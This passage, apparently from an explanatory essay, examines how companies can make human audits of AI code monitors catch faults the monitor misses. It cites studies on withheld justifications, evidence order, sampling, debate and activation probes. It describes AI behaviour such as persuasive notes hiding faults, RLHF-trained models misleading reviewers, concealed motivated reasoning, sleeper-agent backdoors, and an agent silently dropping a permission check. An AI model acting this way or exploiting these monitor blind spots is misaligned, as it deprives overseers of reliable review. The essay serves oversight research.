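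Researchers can easily run the monitor on every change. Engineers who know the codebase would then review all the faults the monitor missed in either version, along with a random sample of the faults it caught and of the correct changes. The researchers would weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. No engineer should see the same change twice. Sessions should be short and include a few obvious faults to check that the engineers are still reading. Several engineers should judge each change, so that one careless person doesn't decide whether it counts as a joint miss.

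Suppose that, out of 100 faults without notes, the monitor misses 10, the engineers miss 20 and both miss 4. The engineers then catch 60% of the monitor's misses. With notes, the monitor misses 30 and the engineers miss 40. If both miss 12, the engineers still catch 60% of the monitor's misses. If both miss 25, the catch rate falls to 17%, as expected if susceptibility is shared. The study would therefore have to report how many faults both miss, as well as each reviewer's own miss rate.

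## What makes a human audit more independent

A monitor and an engineer who read the same note and the same code can easily miss the same fault. A company can reduce this overlap by changing what the engineer reads, when she learns the monitor's verdict, and which other checks supplement her review. Which change helps depends on whether she misses faults because she is persuaded by the note, isn't paying attention, or lacks the ability to spot them.

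### Withholding the justification

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. When Anthropic added the explanations and results back, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which contained only 52 real cases. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse. Because it added both at once, the drop could have come from persuasive explanations, the command results, or the longer record.

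The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Similarly, the judges tested by Cai and colleagues caught more wrong answers without explanations but also rejected more correct ones.

Withholding text also removes facts. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic still withholds command results because they can contain hostile instructions. A separate scanner searches the results for such instructions, so each check covers material that the other doesn't.

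A company also cannot withhold everything persuasive from a monitor, because the monitor needs the user's words to know what the user wants and can misread those words as permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something in the session for permission. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the branch's history.

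The main argument against withholding an agent's reasoning is that the reasoning sometimes exposes a problem. An agent might write that it is dropping the permission check because the check slows down the download, and a monitor that reads only the code could miss that the check is gone. Anthropic therefore regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. A company could run one monitor on each and investigate when either flags a problem. Comparing verdicts with and without the reasoning, as Howe and Carroll did, would also show which verdicts depend on the agent's own account.

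### Whether withholding works for people

The best evidence on people comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check sentences written by Gemini, Google's chat model. The checking model searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then asked online participants to judge the 280 sentences the model had rated with the least confidence, either unaided or with different parts of the model's output. About 70 people took part in each condition.

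People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone. As an audit of the model's ratings, the results look like this:

| What people saw | Right when the model was wrong | Wrong when the model was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 61.5% | 28.7% | 33 points |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 43 points |

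The evidence reduced false alarms without reducing the share of the model's errors that people caught, which rose slightly, though the rise could be chance. When people also saw the model's reasoning and rating, they did even better where the model was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than people working alone where it was wrong. ChatGPT's explanations had similarly made people catch fewer errors in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

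In a later round with the same pool of participants, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, apparently through practice. The quotations no longer helped them on the hard sentences, and the full output, with the model's reasoning, rating and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. Reading a justification may therefore reduce a skilled auditor's accuracy more than a novice's, because the skilled auditor's own judgement is better.

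In the experiment, participants read a fact-checker's reasoning about someone else's sentence, whereas in the invoice case the agent that wrote the code also wrote the note. The agent has more reason to defend its work, so withholding its note might matter more. But some notes are useful. If the note said which function now handles access control, an engineer could go straight to that function and find that it doesn't. If she read the code first and the note afterwards, she could still use the pointer and avoid most of the persuasion.

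### Evidence the agent didn't write

Hiding the note doesn't help an engineer who can't tell whether the shared helper checks permissions. She needs independent evidence, such as the helper's code or a test result.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measures how much such evidence helps AI judges. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this careful reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range.

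Three judges assessed 1,100 claims, with and without the document each claim was supposed to rest on. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims rejected and the share of good claims accepted, rose from 0.565–0.587 without the document to 0.775–0.795 with it. A better model didn't make up for a missing source. On a set of AI-written answers with marked errors, judges received a score combining how many errors they found with how many of their complaints were correct. The most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source, while a cheaper one scored 0.336 with it.

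More evidence isn't always better, as the results for news summaries show:

| What the judge saw with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| The news article | 84% | 31% |
| The article and a correct summary by a person | 93% | 70% |

Giving the judge the article improved its judgments because it stopped flagging correct sentences, though it also found slightly fewer errors. Adding the human summary undid most of the gain. The researchers suspect that the judge compared the two summaries and objected to anything that appeared in only one. Similarly, an engineer reviewing code might reject a sound change because it differs from how she would have written it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

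An irrelevant source can look helpful if a company counts only the errors caught. When the researchers gave a judge the source for a different question, it found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but only because it flagged more overall. Its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

Finding and reading the right source takes time, but a reviewer may not need to read all of it. A judge given only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as with the full text but raised slightly more false alarms. For the invoice change, the relevant parts would be the helper function and the rule that customers may see only their own invoices.

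All of these results come from AI judges, and people with a good source can still be misled. Reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could consult the story or run their own tests, yet they approved more wrong answers after the agent was trained with RLHF. This was partly because they were short of time, and partly because the agent sometimes picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made the answer hard to refute even for reviewers who checked the story. Evidence is more useful when the agent hasn't chosen it and the reviewer has time to read it.

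Giving the same source to the monitor and the engineer makes both more accurate, but they may still miss the same faults. They are more likely to miss different faults if each has evidence the other lacks, as with the students who read the railway programs' code and those who tested it.

### Getting the human verdict first

The joint-miss formula assumes that neither reviewer sees the other's verdict. Many review tools break that assumption by showing the human reviewer the AI's verdict before she starts.

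A verdict can influence people more when they see it before the evidence. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews influenced shoppers who saw it before the reviews more than those who saw it afterwards, while the reviews themselves had the same influence in either order. However, those shoppers were forming opinions and had no errors to catch.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether it matters if radiologists see an AI's findings before or after making their own diagnosis. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each read 40 X-rays and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, while eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags and could then revise it. The first group agreed with 71% of the flags, compared with 65% in the second.

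For findings on which radiologists usually agree, the published error rates can be turned into catch rates:

| | AI flags shown immediately | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Caught findings that the AI missed | 73% | 75% |
| Repeated the AI's false alarms | 41% | 36% |
| Missed findings that the AI flagged correctly | 11% | 8% |
| Added false alarms where the AI had none | 4% | 6% |

Recording a diagnosis first made almost no difference to how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught. It seems to have helped them reject the AI's false alarms, but there were so few radiologists that this difference could be due to chance. The order mattered less for findings that need urgent treatment, perhaps because radiologists look harder for those whatever the AI suggests.

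The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Since the AI was more accurate than they were overall, they probably kept many mistakes that it could have corrected.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI's estimate moved about halfway towards it from their own initial assessment, and time pressure strengthened the effect. An engineer's initial verdict protects an audit only if it still counts after she sees the monitor's. A company could keep her first verdict on record and have a third person settle any disagreement with the monitor, instead of letting her quietly withdraw her objection.

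An AI's code review comments may influence human reviewers more by directing their attention than by what they claim. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a list of comments written by ChatGPT. Developers who had the list kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the places it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than developers working from scratch, but no more serious ones.

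Developers who worked from scratch also varied widely in which parts of a program they commented on. This variety helps an audit, because an engineer who looks where the monitor didn't may find what it missed. If the monitor's only comment on the invoice change is about a badly named variable, that comment may lead her to check the variable, agree and approve the change without examining the rest. She can avoid this by reading the code before the comments.

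The delay may add little time to reviews, since even a list that identified every planted problem didn't make them faster. Developers still had to understand and verify each comment. But they may dislike waiting. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried two AI review tools and mostly preferred the one that gave its review upfront to the one that answered questions on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

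### Sampling what the monitor passed

People are often asked to check only the cases where a model is unsure. Jain and colleagues did this with their fact-checker, accepting its rating on 1,638 sentences and sending the other 280 to people. Using the majority vote of people who had seen the quotations raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%.

The published percentages imply that the model rated about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrongly, and that about 125 of those errors were in sentences nobody checked. These unchecked errors made up roughly three quarters of the errors that remained after the human review. They are the errors most like the invoice change, because the monitor was confident about them.

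A random sample of what the monitor passed will include some of these errors, but auditing it catches few of them directly. In the earlier example, the monitor passes 9,000 good changes and 220 bad ones. A random sample of 500 would contain about 12 bad changes. An engineer who catches 42% of the monitor's misses would find 5 of them and raise about 24 false alarms. More than 200 bad changes would still go through, either unexamined or unnoticed.

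The sample is more useful as a measurement. The engineer finds faults in 1.0% of the changes she reads, after someone has checked her flags and removed the false alarms. The true share is 2.4%, because she catches only 42% of the faults that the monitor missed. If the company knows that rate, it can divide 1.0% by 0.42 and get the right figure. If it uses her 68% catch rate for errors of all kinds, it gets 1.5% and concludes that the monitor is much better than it is. To correct the estimate, the company has to plant faults that the monitor has already missed and count how many she finds.

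Sampling can also reduce inattention, a likely cause of many misses in Anthropic's study of professional testers. An engineer who reads twenty changes a day can give each one far more time than an engineer who reads two hundred. But to find as many faults in total, she would have to be ten times as likely to catch each one. A company that wants to prevent harm as well as measure it should sample more heavily where a miss would do serious harm, such as in code that controls who can see customers' data. It can then weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

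Random sampling doesn't make an engineer harder to persuade or better able to spot problems. If the same kind of note convinces both her and the monitor, it will still convince her when the changes she reviews are chosen at random, and the sample will make the monitor look safe. Sampling works best when she is also given different material to read.

### Critiques and debate

A counterargument can help both a reviewer who has been persuaded and one who could not find the problem herself, because it gives her a reason for doubt that she might not have thought of. Its value depends on whether she can check it. An engineer can confirm in a minute that "this line returns the invoice without checking who asked for it", whereas "this change is safe" is a claim about everything the code might do.

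*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a favourable case. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The filing must meet a list of requirements, such as giving the date of the last payment on a debt. People with an AI assistant correctly rejected more of the serious defects than people without one, and worked faster. They sometimes relied on the assistant too much but still caught most of its mistakes. The researchers suggest using such assistants for tasks where checking an answer takes less time than producing one.

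Showing people arguments for both sides helps less reliably. In the fact-checking experiment, some people read two write-ups by the model, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. They did no better than people working alone, and significantly worse than people who saw only the quotations. The write-ups didn't make them repeat the model's errors, but didn't help them where it was right either, so they may have ignored both. Other experiments had more encouraging results. Debate improved people's judgements of COVID-19 claims in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. Arguments for both answers also seemed to help people when the model was wrong in the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues. These results differ too much for a company to assume that a debate will improve its audit.

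A critic can also share the monitor's blind spots. If the two are similar models, the critic may also miss an absent permission check. Assigning it to argue that the change is unsafe at least forces it to look for a fault, but it will also object to good changes, and the engineer has to spend time on those objections. Jain and colleagues note another limit from earlier work with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to criticize AI output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

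### Fixed rules

Ordinary software applies a rule the same way no matter how persuasive the justification is or how many changes it has already checked. The billing company could refuse to merge any change to the invoice code unless an automated test confirms that one customer can't download another's invoice. The test would block the faulty change however good the note was, and whether or not the engineer was paying attention. It would also help an engineer who doesn't know the billing code, as long as someone who does has written the test.

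A rule is weaker when a model has to apply it. Anthropic's classifier has a list of rules, but it still has to judge whether the user authorized an action, and its mistakes were usually in that judgement. In auto mode, the rules that work without a model's judgement mostly allow actions, such as edits inside the project folder and a fixed list of actions that only read or search files.

Fixed rules cover only what someone anticipated, and they repeat the same mistake every time. For example, Anthropic removes some broad user-set permissions when auto mode starts, but acknowledges that its list of permissions to remove will always be incomplete.

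Some checks fall between a fixed rule and a general judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tests a small model that only classifies whether a source supports, contradicts or leaves open a given statement. In answers that stayed close to their sources, it found 93% of the errors, against 92% for a large language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which reword their sources heavily, it performed close to chance. A reassuring tone plays no part in such a narrow check, but its weaknesses are large enough that it has to run alongside other reviewers.

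### Probes of a model's internal activations

A monitor can examine an agent's activations, the numbers its model computes internally while writing, instead of reading the text. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labeled examples which patterns of activations go with a certain behaviour. A polished explanation doesn't directly persuade a probe, because the probe doesn't process it as an argument.

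In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested probes on motivated reasoning. They asked three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a label in the text that marked an option as correct. They classed a model's reasoning as motivated if it chose the hinted answer only when it saw the hint.

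The two cases can look identical because the model may give a sensible argument in both without mentioning the hint. A GPT-5 nano monitor read the question, hint, reasoning and answer, and tried to tell the two cases apart. Probes of the model's activations at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma models and by a smaller margin for a Llama model. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the monitor.

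In one of the Qwen model's tests, another probe identified the hinted answer almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, barely at all in the middle, and almost perfectly again near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it settles on its answer. That would explain why a reader who follows the argument step by step sees nothing suspicious.

The comparison favours the probes because they learned from thousands of labelled examples of the same kinds of hint, while the monitor was a small general model that had only a written description of the hint. A larger monitor, or one trained on the same examples, might do better. The probes detect whether a hint influenced the answer, not whether the answer is wrong. If the agent dropped the permission check by mistake, it may have had no hidden motive for a probe to find.

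Wen and colleagues had earlier found that a probe can fail badly on models unlike those it was designed for. They adapted a method that was almost perfect at detecting "sleeper agents", models that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. On their own models, which had become misleading through RLHF, the method did hardly better than guessing, even after they tried many settings. A sleeper agent has learned to behave differently when the trigger appears, and its activations may reflect the difference. A model that has only learned to write convincing answers may not represent its wrong ones as wrong, so a probe would have nothing to detect.

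An engineer can't read activations, so a probe would mainly help a company choose which of the monitor's approvals she should examine closely. The probe would also need access to the agent's internals, which a company that rents its agent from a developer usually doesn't have. Before relying on a probe, the company or the developer would have to test it on errors from ordinary training that the monitor had already passed, because a probe that works only on planted deception wouldn't flag the invoice change.
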